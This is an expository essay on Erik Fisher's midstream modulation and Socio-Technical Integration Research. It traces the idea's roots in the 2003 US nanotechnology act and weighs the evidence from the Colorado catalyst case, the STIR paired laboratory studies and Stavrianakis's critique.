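# Midstream modulation and Socio-Technical Integration Research: Erik Fisher's work inside laboratories

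## The idea of midstream modulation

Midstream modulation is the idea in science policy that scientists and engineers can bring social considerations into a technology through the decisions they make during research, before there is a product to regulate. Erik Fisher, who directs the Center for Responsible Innovation at Arizona State University, proposed it in 2006 with Roop Mahajan, a mechanical engineer, and Carl Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*. Fisher built a method on the idea, called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). A scholar from the humanities or social sciences joins a laboratory, typically for twelve weeks, and regularly talks researchers through decisions they are about to make, using a sheet with four headings. Fisher first tried this in an engineering laboratory in Colorado. Others have since used the method in fields from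 nanotechnology to artificial intelligence, as Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) note in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*.

Fisher came to laboratories from the humanities. He had studied philosophy, mathematics and classics, and from 1999 to 2003 he was humanities adviser to the engineering college at the University of Colorado, according to the biographical note in Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006). That article is about a statute that largely explains why the idea of midstream modulation appeared when it did.

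### A law without a precedent

In December 2003 the United States enacted the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153). It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Of the eleven activities Congress listed for the new programme, the seventh was to speed nanotechnology into the private sector, and the tenth was to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns were considered during development. Congress named four ways to do the latter: a research programme on such concerns, related activities at the new research centres, public discussions such as citizens' panels, and, "insofar as possible", the integration of research on societal concerns with nanotechnology research itself.

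The last of these, integration, caught Fisher and Mahajan's attention because it could let societal research alter the course of the technical work. A research programme on societal concerns can produce reports that no engineer reads, and a centre can run an ethics activity near a laboratory without either affecting the other. Fisher and Mahajan knew of no federally funded technology programme that had achieved integration. They also doubted how seriously Congress meant it. The House Science Committee had voted down an amendment reserving at least five per cent of the programme's money for societal and ethical research, and Congress had called for haste in the seventh activity but reflection in the tenth.

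The nearest precedent was the Human Genome Project's Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* states that the programme's charge was to examine the issues and "assist in the development of policy recommendations and guidelines". It therefore advised policy makers and regulators but had no role in the geneticists' daily decisions. Fisher and colleagues grant that it sometimes influenced policy, but they report wide criticism that it lacked the capacity to carry out its mission.

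The political theorist Langdon Winner had warned Congress against repeating the arrangement. In his April 2003 testimony, abridged in the newsletter NetFuture (2003), he advised against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act" that would create a new profession. He argued that scholars who study the ethics of new technologies tend to drift towards comfortable questions, and that bioethicists "rarely say 'no.'" He proposed panels of ordinary citizens as a remedy. Fisher and his co-authors responded to the same complaint by looking for a way into the laboratory instead.

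### Between too early and too late

Their argument starts from a division of labour in which some institutions promote technology and others restrain it. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, had already wanted to soften this division. The institutions that restrain technology have mostly acted after it was developed, through safety rules, product approval and the market. Reformers tried to intervene earlier. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress until 1995, tried to forecast the effects of technologies so that legislators could decide what to fund and how to regulate it. Advocates of "upstream engagement", a movement prominent in Britain when the 2006 paper appeared, wanted citizens and scientists to talk before a technology had gained momentum.

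Both responses run into a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Funding decisions therefore tend to come too early to take account of a technology's effects, while regulation tends to come too late to change it easily.

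Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham then turn to the stage between funding and regulation, the research itself. Researchers adjust their objectives as results come in, obstacles turn up and particular applications come into view, rather than simply carrying out the plan a funding agency approved. Nobody could have predicted these changes when awarding the grant, and no regulator can easily reverse them afterwards, but while they are happening, the people in the laboratory are still making choices. Fisher and his colleagues conclude that research itself offers a chance to influence a technology "more concretely than upstream and more flexibly than downstream", and that researchers are best placed to take it.

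They define the stages by the kind of decision that belongs to each:

- **Upstream**, policy makers authorise research: they set budgets, agendas and priorities.
- **Midstream**, scientists and engineers implement it, from laboratory science through to product development.
- **Downstream**, users, markets and regulators adopt the results, where "adopt" also covers modifying or rejecting them.

In an April 2006 poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, Fisher describes decisions before and after research as being about whether to do something, such as fund a line of work or approve a product, and decisions during research as being about how to carry it out.

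In a hypothetical case, a public agency pays a university group to develop a membrane for household water filters. When it awards the grant, nobody knows which polymer will work or what will happen to the used filters. By the time a regulator examines the finished product, a manufacturer has built a production line around one polymer. In the years between, a doctoral student chooses polymers, additives, cleaning agents and test conditions, often several in a week, and each choice narrows the options for the final filter.

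The argument is comparative and does not resolve the dilemma. The middle of the process could combine the weaknesses of the early and late stages as easily as their strengths. The student still cannot foresee most of the filter's effects, and the grant has already committed the group to membranes. Fisher's poster contains a hint of this. The graduate researchers in Colorado had real influence over technical decisions but found possible harms hard to identify, which Fisher thought might be because it was too early in the research. How much people can change and foresee at midstream will differ from one laboratory to the next.

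The stream metaphor can be criticised for resembling the "linear model" that science policy relied on for decades, in which public money goes into basic research, and then applied research, products and social benefits follow in that order. Fisher and colleagues reject the linear model outright. Ongoing research often influences funding policy, applied work can lead to basic research, and society influences both throughout, so they draw their own diagram with feedback arrows and describe the stages as overlapping. They keep the metaphor because funding is still a main influence on research, and because finished technologies do contribute to what happens to their users. Advocates of upstream engagement had taken the position of the public, who receive the results of research, whereas the 2006 paper takes the position of researchers in the middle. This defence of the metaphor is sufficient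 because the argument needs only that some choices stay open during research, which would be true however much later stages influenced earlier ones.

### What modulation means

The term "modulation" comes from Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. Rip held that technical change has a momentum of its own, arising from the interactions of many firms, laboratories, users and agencies, and that no single actor can command it. Attempts to force it often fail or backfire. People can still nudge developments that are already under way, which Rip called modulation, but to do it well they need to understand the process and their own place in it.

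Rip and the historian Johan Schot applied the concept to constructive technology assessment, which developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark. Its practitioners try to influence the design of a technology rather than only study its effects. Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* explains that they do this chiefly by involving more people in the design process, such as consumers, citizens and employees who will live with the result. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham keep the modest expectations of control and the emphasis on self-understanding, but they begin with the people already involved in the research. They define midstream modulation as a change in research activities that respects existing constraints and also responds to wider social goals or considerations.

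They distinguish three phases, and the water filter can serve for all of them.

The first is *de facto* modulation, which goes on all the time. The student tests each membrane with tap water because earlier papers from the group did so, the test rig connects to the tap, and the results are easy to compare. These facts are as much social as technical, and they shape the research, but the student does not think of the choice of water as a decision.

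In *reflexive* modulation, the researcher notices the social assumptions in the work and their own role in it. When somebody asks who will use the filter, the student realises that testing with tap water represents households with a treated supply and leaves out families who use well water, which may contain far more iron. The student also recognises their own part in this, because the group will use these test results to pick the polymer for the next stage.

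The 2006 paper calls the third phase goal-directed modulation, and later work calls it *deliberate*. The student adds iron-rich well water to the tests and replaces one additive when it clogs. The grant, the equipment and the aim of making a filter stay the same, but the student has made a small decision differently for a reason that previously played no part in it.

Fisher and colleagues present this sequence as a hope that reflection on what is already happening would "ideally" make purposeful change possible. Definitions of the last phase, deliberate modulation, have also shifted slightly. STIR's own project description counts a decision as deliberate when it takes social aspects "more explicitly into account", while Yaddanapudi and colleagues require a tangible, observable change in practice. If the student thinks hard about well owners and then, for good reasons, keeps using tap water,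 that could count as deliberate modulation under the first definition but not under the second. The difference matters when adding up what the method has achieved.

### Objections and replies

Researchers may seldom be able to change a technology's course, because physical limits, money, available expertise and institutional pressure all constrain a laboratory. The authors write that openings for such changes "may in fact be relatively few", especially before design work begins, while openings for greater awareness "may abound". They argue that awareness logically comes first, since nobody can knowingly act differently without first seeing what they do now. Visible changes are therefore not the immediate objective. They add that reflection may help research planning and stimulate creativity, which would give a laboratory a reason to tolerate it in the meantime.

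This argument is logically sound, but it sets a lower standard for success. The case for working midstream was that earlier and later interventions had failed to change technologies in time. If midstream work mostly produces more thoughtful researchers who build the same membrane, the family with the well is no better off. The 2006 paper doesn't estimate how often awareness leads to a different decision, and it hardly could have, since its authors had little evidence from beyond a single laboratory.

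A harder objection is that modulation needs a purpose. Fisher and colleagues quote Schot and Rip's own warning that modulation is "an empty phrase" unless someone specifies the goals or criteria that guide it. Changing a project in light of social considerations could mean making it safer, cheaper, more popular or more useful to an army. Fisher and colleagues answer that reflexive modulation should lead to modulation with a goal, which may be explicit or implicit and may come from inside or outside the laboratory. They decline to say what the goal should be. Several sets of principles are available, from industrial ecology to the rules for research on human subjects, but they think the first task is to get to the point where any such principles make sense to laboratory researchers.

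Schot had faced the same problem and responded by setting standards for the process. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot 2001) says that constructive technology assessment does not automatically serve a substantive goal such as sustainability, and judges it by whether it fosters anticipation, reflexivity and social learning. Midstream modulation, with its emphasis on reflexivity, has ended up close to this position. The change of name from "goal-directed" to "deliberate" fits, since a decision can be deliberate without serving a declared goal. In *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries*, Palmeros Parada, Asveld and colleagues (2020) contrast midstream modulation with value sensitive design, in which designers set out to support particular human values. They observe that midstream modulation has no such target,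 and cite Fisher and Daan Schuurbiers as saying that it is meant to "stir" the process, not to "shape" it.

The restraint is practical because researchers are more likely to work with a visitor who asks questions than with one who has already judged their work. But the three phases describe only how a decision came about, not whether it was good. A company that learns the public is uneasy about an additive might switch to one that is less conspicuous but no safer. It would arguably have modulated its research deliberately, and calling that a failure requires a standard that the three phases don't provide.

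Fisher and colleagues argue that their approach complements public engagement and works best alongside it. They are responding to the objection that teaching a few scientists to reflect is an odd remedy if the problem with technology is that a few people decide for the many. They argue that public engagement needs something like their approach because scientists must later apply what they learn from a citizens' panel in work that necessarily excludes most of the public, and it is often unclear how a broad social concern bears on a particular experiment. Engagement addresses scientists as citizens, but its aims can succeed only if they also act on it in their scientific work.

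The point about application is persuasive, and advocates of upstream engagement had said little about it. But the authors also describe internal shaping as "in some cases even" a practical alternative to external engagement, not only a complement to it. They recommend presenting it to researchers as a way to help them meet their existing goals, which is close to the cosiness between scholars and scientists that Winner had warned Congress about. They also don't explain how the results of a public discussion would reach researchers in the laboratory. The 2003 act has the same gap. Congress directed that the recommendations of citizens' panels go to the National Science and Technology Council, which sets the programme's goals, but it provided no route from the panels to the laboratories.

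## The decision protocol and its first trial in a Colorado laboratory

Fisher worked out how to put the idea into practice in Mahajan's laboratory, the Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory at the University of Colorado, Boulder. Mahajan encouraged him to join, according to Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*. A biographical note from CSPO, the science-policy consortium at Arizona State University where Fisher later worked, lists his role in Colorado as "Embedded Humanist". The engagement lasted 33 months, according to Fisher and Guston (2012) in *STIR*, a report on the project that followed. *Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) describes the twelve weeks of the engagement in which Fisher worked with three graduate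 researchers.

Congress had called for integration in 2003 without explaining how to do it. Fisher and Mahajan wanted to know whether it was possible and useful in a working laboratory. They studied how engineers make decisions and set aside the question of which societal concerns matter. They write that they tried only to make the researchers aware that they could change their decisions, not to change the decisions themselves.

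In the April 2006 poster, Fisher reasoned that an engineer's choice in the laboratory is potentially a policy decision if the research will have social consequences. Goals drive such a choice, while constraints and the available alternatives limit it. An outsider could therefore influence it by adding a constraint, such as a rule about waste, or by helping the researcher see another option. Fisher planned to do both. Later that year, Fisher and colleagues distinguished strategies that open up new options from those that close research down by adding constraints, and the best-known change in Colorado came from a new option.

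The students had room to make such choices because much of the work was trial and error and they were responsible for carrying it out. But they regarded societal concerns as the group leader's responsibility, and Fisher took this to imply that other people deal with them before the research begins. He also looked for discussion of the wider aspects of the work, including its risks, before the collaboration started. In his October talk *Laboratory Engagements*, Fisher (2008) reported no evidence of it in setting priorities, designing experiments, writing papers or assessing doctoral work. When he raised such matters, some researchers told him "it's not our job" or that others would decide.

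### The four parts of the protocol

Fisher defines a decision as a commitment to a course of action, which covers much more than the formal choices a group makes in meetings. By this definition, a student who loads the furnace with the usual chemical has made a decision, even if the student never considered another chemical.

The protocol examines one such decision at a time. In the early five-step version on Fisher's poster, the researcher identified the decision, the alternatives and the considerations behind it, recorded the choice with its reasons, and went back over the steps as necessary. By 2008 he was presenting the protocol in four parts.

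The *opportunity* is the problem that calls for a decision, as the researcher frames it. *Considerations* are whatever constrains or enables the choice, from the size of a sample to the researcher's own values. *Alternatives* are the options the researcher perceives as available. A technique that is common elsewhere but has not occurred to the researcher doesn't appear on the sheet, and the researcher and the embedded scholar can then discuss its absence. *Outcomes* are the researcher's responses to the opportunity, which often produce a new opportunity and restart the process.

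Fisher and colleagues used a written scheme rather than open conversation because, they argue, people become more aware of their own activities when they represent them in a semi-formal way. They cite earlier work in which engineering undergraduates came to understand technical writing and product design better by setting them out as repeated steps. The headings also suit engineers, who are used to describing a problem by its requirements and possible solutions. Fisher attributes the protocol's ability to feed observations back into the research to this fit with the laboratory's culture.

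His guiding question was "Can decisions be otherwise?", and it is most useful before the student runs the experiment, when the answer can still be yes. A conversation afterward can explain or justify the run, but it cannot add an option to it. Fisher and Guston think that over repeated sessions the researcher's considerations become more numerous and varied, and may come to include environmental or ethical ones. They think the alternatives also increase, as the researcher notices options that had seemed unworkable or had gone unseen. Occasionally, in their account, the new considerations and alternatives interact, and the researcher makes a different decision.

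Fisher admits that the categories overlap. The same item could go under opportunity or considerations, and the considerations heading had to cover social networks, organisational structures, equipment and visions of the future. He describes this as a concession to collaboration, because a social scientist would want finer categories but the engineer had to be able to use the sheet. Since an item can go under either heading, a later count showing that a researcher's considerations have increased depends partly on who filled in the sheet.

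### Nanotubes in a fibre

In Fisher's most detailed example, a researcher wanted to grow carbon nanotubes (hollow cylinders of carbon thousands of times thinner than a hair) inside a fibre.

The opportunity was to find out whether this could be done at all. The considerations included the fibre's properties, its very small size and the experimental procedure. The researcher did not know whether the result would have any application but thought it was worth trying to find out.

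Growing nanotubes in this way requires tiny particles of a metal, commonly iron, as a catalyst. A gas containing carbon breaks down on the particles in a hot furnace, and the carbon that gathers on each particle grows out of it as a tube. The choice of catalyst therefore depends largely on how to get iron particles of the right size to the right place. Ferrocene, a compound of iron, carbon and hydrogen, evaporates easily, and its vapour breaks down in the furnace and releases iron, which can settle on the equipment as well as on the target. Ferrofluid is a liquid containing fine magnetic particles, usually iron oxide, and a researcher can put it directly on the surface where the tubes should grow.

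Under alternatives, the researcher first said, "I can only think of Ferrocene", and then, "Maybe ferrofluid". Ferrocene was "messy", and the experiment with it failed. The ferrofluid experiment was, in the researcher's words, "actually turning out to be something".

The experiment, which began without a known application, became part of a doctoral dissertation dated August 2007. The abstract, which Fisher reproduced in his talk, reports growing nanotubes on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst. By changing how the catalyst was deposited, the researcher obtained nanotubes 30 to 70 nanometres in diameter and up to several micrometres long. Nanotubes also grew inside quartz tubes and fibres as small as 50 micrometres, about the width of a fine hair, with the proposed use of moving fluids. The other proposed uses were in heat detectors and in coatings that conduct heat between surfaces.

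Gorman and colleagues report that the new catalyst increased the yield, made the process cleaner and reduced instrument fouling. They rely on a 2010 article by Fisher and Mahajan, and Gorman had commented on an early version of the protocol, so their account is not independent evidence of what happened.

Fisher classed the switch as a change related to environment, health and safety. That is plausible, because a cleaner process should leave less residue for a student to remove and throw away. Fisher and Lightner (2009) point out in *Entering the Social Experiment* that research on the toxicity of nanomaterials was still at an early stage and nobody knew the hazards, so a student handling residue could not rely on settled rules. However, Fisher's slides contain no measurement of waste or exposure, so the cleaner furnace is only indirect evidence of a safer laboratory.

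### Results from three researchers

Fisher reported that reflexive awareness rose in all three researchers, two moved from initial resistance to support, and one changed laboratory practice. That researcher made four changes: a different catalyst, a modified disposal method, a modified experimental setup and a set of safety rules. Fisher and Mahajan add that the conversations did not hamper the research and brought it some benefit.

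Fisher and colleagues had expected awareness to change more often than practice, but they had drawn on their experience in the same laboratory to form that expectation, so this pattern doesn't independently confirm it.

The increase in awareness is the hardest result to assess. Fisher called it "measured", but in the talk he named no scale, test or scoring method, and he illustrated it with one remark, that a project "could have been a whole different thing". Fisher and Guston say more about the evidence in later studies, which was what researchers said about their work and how their talk and behaviour changed over time. Typically, a researcher at first denied making decisions and later acknowledged making them.

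If Fisher assessed awareness the same way in Colorado, "measured" means that he compared earlier and later statements and judged that they had changed. Such a judgement can be sound, since twelve weeks of regular contact gives an observer plenty of evidence. But a person who answers questions about alternatives every week will learn to talk about alternatives, and Fisher was judging answers to questions he had designed himself.

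The move from resistance to support should also be interpreted cautiously. Mahajan ran the laboratory, advised Fisher on the project and wrote up the study with him. Fisher and Lightner stress that much depends on a laboratory director, who influences what students can discuss. Mahajan's backing probably made the study possible, but it also gave students a reason to be polite about it. Still, some of them told Fisher plainly that his questions were not their job, which suggests they didn't feel obliged to flatter him.

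Fisher presented two other cases in the same talk. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, during a discussion of a safety briefing, one participant warned against going over to the "dark side" of science by talking about risks, but the group still committed to more briefings. After a workshop on public values at Arizona State University, faculty members reported useful new research ideas and scheduled regular meetings. Fisher concluded that such conversations brought a net gain, though he conceded that they had temporarily dampened the scientists' outlook. He listed changes in how someone carried out experiments only for the Colorado case.

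### Would the researcher have switched anyway?

Fisher and Mahajan attribute the changes to the study, and Fisher credits the discussions with salvaging a research project. The researcher's own words offer some support. The researcher could think of only one catalyst, then thought of ferrofluid when asked about alternatives, so the question apparently helped. Fisher did not have to propose ferrofluid himself, because asking for alternatives influences the research even when the visitor has no preference among them.

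But the researcher had ordinary reasons to look for another catalyst. Ferrocene was messy, the experiment had failed, and Fisher's own poster describes trial and error as normal for graduate researchers in the laboratory. The order of events would help show whether the protocol contributed to the change. If ferrofluid came up in conversation before the ferrocene experiment failed, the protocol had supplied an option that was ready when the researcher needed it, but if it came up afterwards, the failure alone might have prompted the search. Fisher's slides group the quotations by the parts of the protocol and give no dates, so either order is possible.

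The study also had no comparable researcher whom Fisher left alone. The other two researchers took part without changing their practice, which suggests that the conversations were not enough by themselves, but doesn't show whether the third would have changed without them.

The safety rules are better evidence than the new catalyst in one respect, because a failed experiment gives nobody an obvious reason to write them, and the researcher could have grown the same nanotubes without them. A new catalyst may well require a new setup and a different way of disposing of waste, so the other three changes could be a single decision and its consequences. Unfortunately, Fisher says the least about the safety rules. He mentions them in a single line of his talk, without explaining what they were or whether anyone else followed them.

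Fisher's questions most likely helped a researcher who already had reason to try something else, and perhaps made the change happen sooner. That is a real effect, and the case shows in unusual detail how a different experiment can follow a conversation about a decision. Fisher and Guston call the evidence from Colorado "preliminary", which is fair because it covers one person's changes in one laboratory and was recorded by the inventor of the method.

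It is also not entirely clear what kind of change this was. Midstream modulation is meant to bring wider social considerations into research, but those in Fisher's summary of the catalyst decision are mostly technical, namely the size of the fibre, its properties and the procedure. Uncertainty about applications comes closest to a social question, and "messy" could refer to a health hazard or just to the work of cleaning the furnace. The researcher may have talked about safety at length in the interviews, but from the quotations alone, a reader could see the switch as good engineering with a welcome side effect.

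Ferrofluid was also the better catalyst for the experiment, so the student gave up nothing by choosing it and gained a result for the dissertation. If ferrofluid had been cleaner but produced fewer nanotubes, the student would have had to decide how much yield to sacrifice for a cleaner process, and the student's degree would have depended on that decision.

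## The STIR project's paired laboratory studies

In 2009 Fisher began to test whether other people, working in other laboratories, could get results like those in Colorado in far less than 33 months. Under a grant from the US National Science Foundation, ten doctoral students would each spend about twelve weeks in each of two laboratories. Fisher and Guston report that the students came from nine universities in six countries and from half a dozen disciplines, including philosophy, political science, anthropology and management.

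Each student's two laboratories worked in similar fields but in different places, usually different countries. If a genetics group in Canada and another in Britain respond differently to the same student, the field of research is unlikely to be the reason, and the student can look instead at national policy or local habits. Fisher asked the students to compare the outside pressure on each laboratory to consider society, how the laboratory already responded, and what their own presence added.

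The original plan was for twenty studies, and the last of them began in Dalian, China, in December 2011. Other students and postdoctoral researchers had meanwhile joined the project, some using the method and some only borrowing from it. In the closing summary of the award, Fisher counts thirty studies in thirteen countries, in fields including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Each study was ideally twelve weeks long, but not all of them followed the protocol.

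*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) gives an unusually full account of one researcher's paired studies. Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, joined a biotechnology department in Delft in autumn 2008 and a photosynthesis group at Arizona State University the following spring. He spent eight to twelve hours a week in the laboratory and worked closely with four doctoral researchers, two in each place. Four others served as controls, which the Colorado study had lacked, and he interviewed them only at the beginning and the end. Schuurbiers quotes the controls only on what they thought at the start, and he doesn't compare how the two groups changed.

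### From denying decisions to noticing them

The students often heard at first that there was nothing to study. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, worked with geneticists, and the director of her first laboratory told her, "We don't really make decisions around here." Bench researchers said much the same. Later, at the end of a session with the protocol, one participant said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Such shifts were typical of the studies, and Fisher and Guston treat them as signs of reflexive modulation.

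Part of the change may be in vocabulary, since a researcher who accepts Fisher's broad definition of a decision will conclude that they make decisions all day. The director may have meant only that the group rarely sat down to choose between policies, which could have been true before and after Conley's visit.

Antonio Calleja-López, a philosopher, had an exchange that is harder to explain in this way. A researcher had assured him that there were no politics in the laboratory. When Calleja-López asked about a technical diagram the researcher had drawn of his project, the researcher himself pointed to one place on it where there were politics, then to another, and finally exclaimed, "politics is everywhere!"

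Schuurbiers classifies what researchers learned as first-order or second-order reflection. In first-order reflection, researchers look for better ways to achieve their existing aims, such as saving time on a procedure or following safety rules. In second-order reflection, they examine the values and assumptions behind those aims, such as the belief that science benefits society most when nobody demands that it be useful.

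First-order reflection came easily. One Delft researcher found an error in a calculation after rereading his sources, and said that having to explain his work to Schuurbiers had forced him to think. But he had also been preparing a talk for a work meeting, and he gave the two equal credit, saying "it comes from both sides so to say". Few participants in any of the studies were this careful about causes, but the larger changes are also best understood as having more than one cause.

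### Four changes in practice

The best-documented change concerned lab coats. Schuurbiers had noticed researchers putting on two plastic gloves to protect their skin from acrylamide, a toxic ingredient of laboratory gels, and then opening a cupboard without taking one off. He described this in a presentation as a guest at the group's last lab meeting of his stay. A fierce debate followed about safety rules, especially about coats, which some people strongly favoured but nobody seemed to wear. Within days several members of the group were wearing them.

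One of them wrote to him to explain. Drops of a chemical had often landed on the researcher's clothes while the lab coat lay "clean and ironed on my chair". The researcher had already been thinking of wearing it, even though it would raise eyebrows. The presentation was a reminder, and then on the Monday a colleague came in wearing a coat, so the researcher would not be the only one.

Schuurbiers says that collaborative work structured by midstream modulation achieved what the regulations had not. That is fair, but a critical talk to the whole group started the debate, not the protocol's questions alone. The talk worked because a rule already existed, some people already wanted to follow it, and someone went first. Schuurbiers noticed the detail about the gloves over twelve weeks of observation, and an inspector on a short visit might well have missed it.

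Paul Ellwood, a management scholar, reported that a researcher changed direction while studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates after washing. Tests of the wet part of the cycle had found no sticking, so he turned to the dry part, where the results were much more informative. According to Fisher and Guston, the switch had come up in an earlier session with the protocol. Ellwood concluded that the protocol let the researcher work through a wider range of issues than his commercial partners had raised.

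Disappointing results alone might have prompted the switch, as with the new catalyst in Colorado, but Ellwood's evidence on timing is better because he places the idea in a session before the switch. Fisher and Guston don't say whether the researcher hoped or feared that the particles would stick. The dry tests served public health if he was worried about people swallowing the particles, or the product if he was developing a coating for glassware.

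Bastien Miorin, a master's student associated with the project, talked to a researcher in an American environmental engineering laboratory about how the group disposed of nanomaterials. The researcher had been throwing them away with the municipal waste. He stopped doing so and called a lab meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste, but neither he nor the group could settle the question.

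The project's two annual reports give these events in different orders. In February 2011, Fisher and Guston wrote that the researcher stopped using the municipal waste, that the meeting reached no conclusion, and that he meanwhile said the dialogue may have been a "waste of time" because it had slowed his research without a clear benefit. In the January 2012 version, he first calls it a waste of time and dismisses the public's possible concerns, then changes his practice soon afterwards. The later version reads as the conversion of a sceptic, whereas in the earlier one he still doubted the dialogue even though it had led him to change his practice.

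In both versions, he and Miorin went on to argue together that such discussions are valuable even when they don't produce an answer, since they can reveal gaps in policy that only people working in the lab would notice. The case is also the clearest example among the four of a researcher accepting a burden, because sorting the waste, unlike the new catalyst in Colorado, did not improve the researcher's results.

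Conley's laboratory started a newsletter for patients. She had used the protocol with one researcher and led a discussion of responsible innovation with the whole group. She had also earned unusual trust by learning to do the laboratory's work, including the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA. In her second laboratory, she shared techniques that helped at least one scientist get better results. The newsletter is the only one of the four changes that reached people outside the laboratory, but it is a modest step because a newsletter alone doesn't show geneticists what patients want.

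### How often practice changed, and for how long

Fisher reports that researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the thirty studies, deliberated more about values in 83 per cent, and adjusted procedures or the direction of research in 66 per cent. Awareness changed more often than practice, as in Colorado, but practice still changed more often than the cautious 2006 paper would lead readers to expect. The 66 per cent is a proportion of studies, so a study counted if it produced a single adjustment in twelve weeks, whether that involved a lab coat or a new line of research.

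The scholars were free to depart from the protocol, and Fisher compares their studies by how often they used it to structure the conversations. All eleven studies that used it frequently recorded adjustments to practice. Another eleven used it infrequently, and Fisher's percentages imply that about nine of them recorded adjustments. None of the eight that did not use it to structure the conversations recorded any.

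The difference is striking, but the protocol may not explain all of it. Laboratories that welcome questions are likely to take part in more sessions and also to change more. The lab coats are also hard to attribute to the protocol. Schuurbiers used it regularly, so his study presumably counts in its favour, but the coats appeared after a presentation.

There is less evidence on whether the changes lasted. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that some changes in practice had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought that changes lasted only when they were related to the graduate student's own research motivations. This is one person's impression, and Fisher and Guston don't say which changes survived. If the director was right, a habit like that of Miorin's researcher, which protected other people but didn't help an experiment, would be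 among the least likely to last.

### An objection from Basel

One of the ten students, the anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, came to think that the whole project had this bias. He joined a laboratory in Basel in the summer of 2009. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, he argues that the method strengthened the scientists' existing way of thinking about their work and left no room for the anthropologist's.

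The group engineered bacteria and cell-free systems to make valuable chemicals. Its members agreed that ethics mattered in science but associated it with stem cells, which they did not use. Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher, was improving a process for making the precursor of an antibiotic. Bacteria were becoming resistant to existing drugs, but doctors were not using this class of antibiotic because nobody could produce it cheaply. The laboratory's director had said that such work easily motivated students because it was about saving lives.

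One afternoon Stavrianakis filled in a protocol sheet, as he had more than a hundred times in Basel. He wrote the question of how to bring the drug to market under "opportunity." Under "considerations" he wrote Giovanni's observation that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, but would do so once resistance became serious. He then asked Giovanni what he could do in the meantime. Giovanni said the laboratory could make enough of the drug for clinical trials and look for a pharmaceutical partner. It could also approach cosmetics companies, since the drug worked against acne.

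The purpose of the work had shifted from a global health problem to skin care, and Giovanni apparently felt no tension between the two. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping it would provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni told Stavrianakis that a large local pharmaceutical company had hired him.

By the protocol's own measures the session had gone well, producing a wide range of considerations and a new alternative. But Giovanni already understood his situation, and the sheet helped him manage it. Wide use of an antibiotic encourages resistance to it, so selling this one for acne might have worsened the problem that justified making it. Stavrianakis does not report asking about this, though it was an obvious question. The protocol allows a visitor to raise it and record it under "considerations", but doesn't prompt the question if the researcher doesn't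 think of it.

Stavrianakis found the same difficulty at a project workshop in the summer of 2010. Schuurbiers presented two examples of second-order reflection. In one, a researcher preferred to put a mouse gene rather than a human gene into a micro-organism, partly for ethical reasons. In the other, Schuurbiers had asked a researcher to imagine a future in which building whole organisms from synthetic genes was routine.

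Fisher told Schuurbiers to discount the second example and pressed him on the first, asking, "Did this stick with someone? Did it get taken up later?" Schuurbiers replied that he had only hunches. Fisher then said he was not convinced that any second-order reflection had occurred. When Schuurbiers objected that Fisher was now requiring reflection to have consequences, Fisher denied it but added, "If there are consequences, I care, if there is a problem, I care."

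Stavrianakis's argument can be set out in three premises:

1. A scholar using the protocol starts from decisions the researchers already face and brings no aims from outside, and so accepts the laboratory's aims.
2. The project judges an engagement by whether it leads to changes that are useful to the laboratory.
3. A laboratory can make useful changes without questioning what it is for.

An engagement can therefore succeed completely while the laboratory's aims go unquestioned. The scholar becomes what Stavrianakis calls an actant, a term from the sociology of science for anything, human or not, that modifies what others do. He describes his own role as a "mirror function", showing scientists what was already present in their work. He had hoped for a collaboration in which both sides could name a problem neither would have found alone. His example of such a collaboration is the work of the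 sociologists Vololona Rabeharisoa and Michel Callon with the French Muscular Dystrophy Association, where a disease gave everyone involved a common problem.

Fisher had recognized this concern himself. Reflecting on the project, he told Stavrianakis it might turn out "that we're simply doing the modern project better".

### How far the replies succeed

Fisher gave the students part of his answer at their first workshop, in January 2009. He said that scientists are highly autonomous and that a realistic project has to begin from there. This is a good reason to accept the laboratory's aims on the first day, since a visitor who arrives to correct them may not be allowed back. But it only concerns access, and it doesn't explain why the visitor should still not question those aims in week ten.

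He also said that attempts to control science from outside had been "ineffective", whatever their merits. The unworn lab coats are a small example of a rule failing where a visitor succeeded. But his claim does not hold in general. *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (Wynne, 2011), a commentary on Schuurbiers's study, describes how years of British protest against genetically modified crops, including the destruction of field trials, helped to redirect public research. In 2004 a review for the country's main funder of plant science called for more work on crops without transplanted genes, and the funder began to act on it in 2007. Outsiders had helped to change what plant scientists worked on, a larger change than any of the four in the STIR studies.

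Fisher's best reply is his demand for consequences. A researcher can say thoughtful things to a visitor every week without meaning them, and a change in behaviour is one of the few signs that the talk mattered. The demand also weakens the second premise, because a consequence does not have to be useful to the laboratory. Miorin's researcher changed his practice somewhat to his own disadvantage, and the project counted the change as a finding. Stavrianakis thinks Fisher justifies the work through first-order improvements, but in the exchange Stavrianakis quotes, Fisher also says he would care "if there is a problem".

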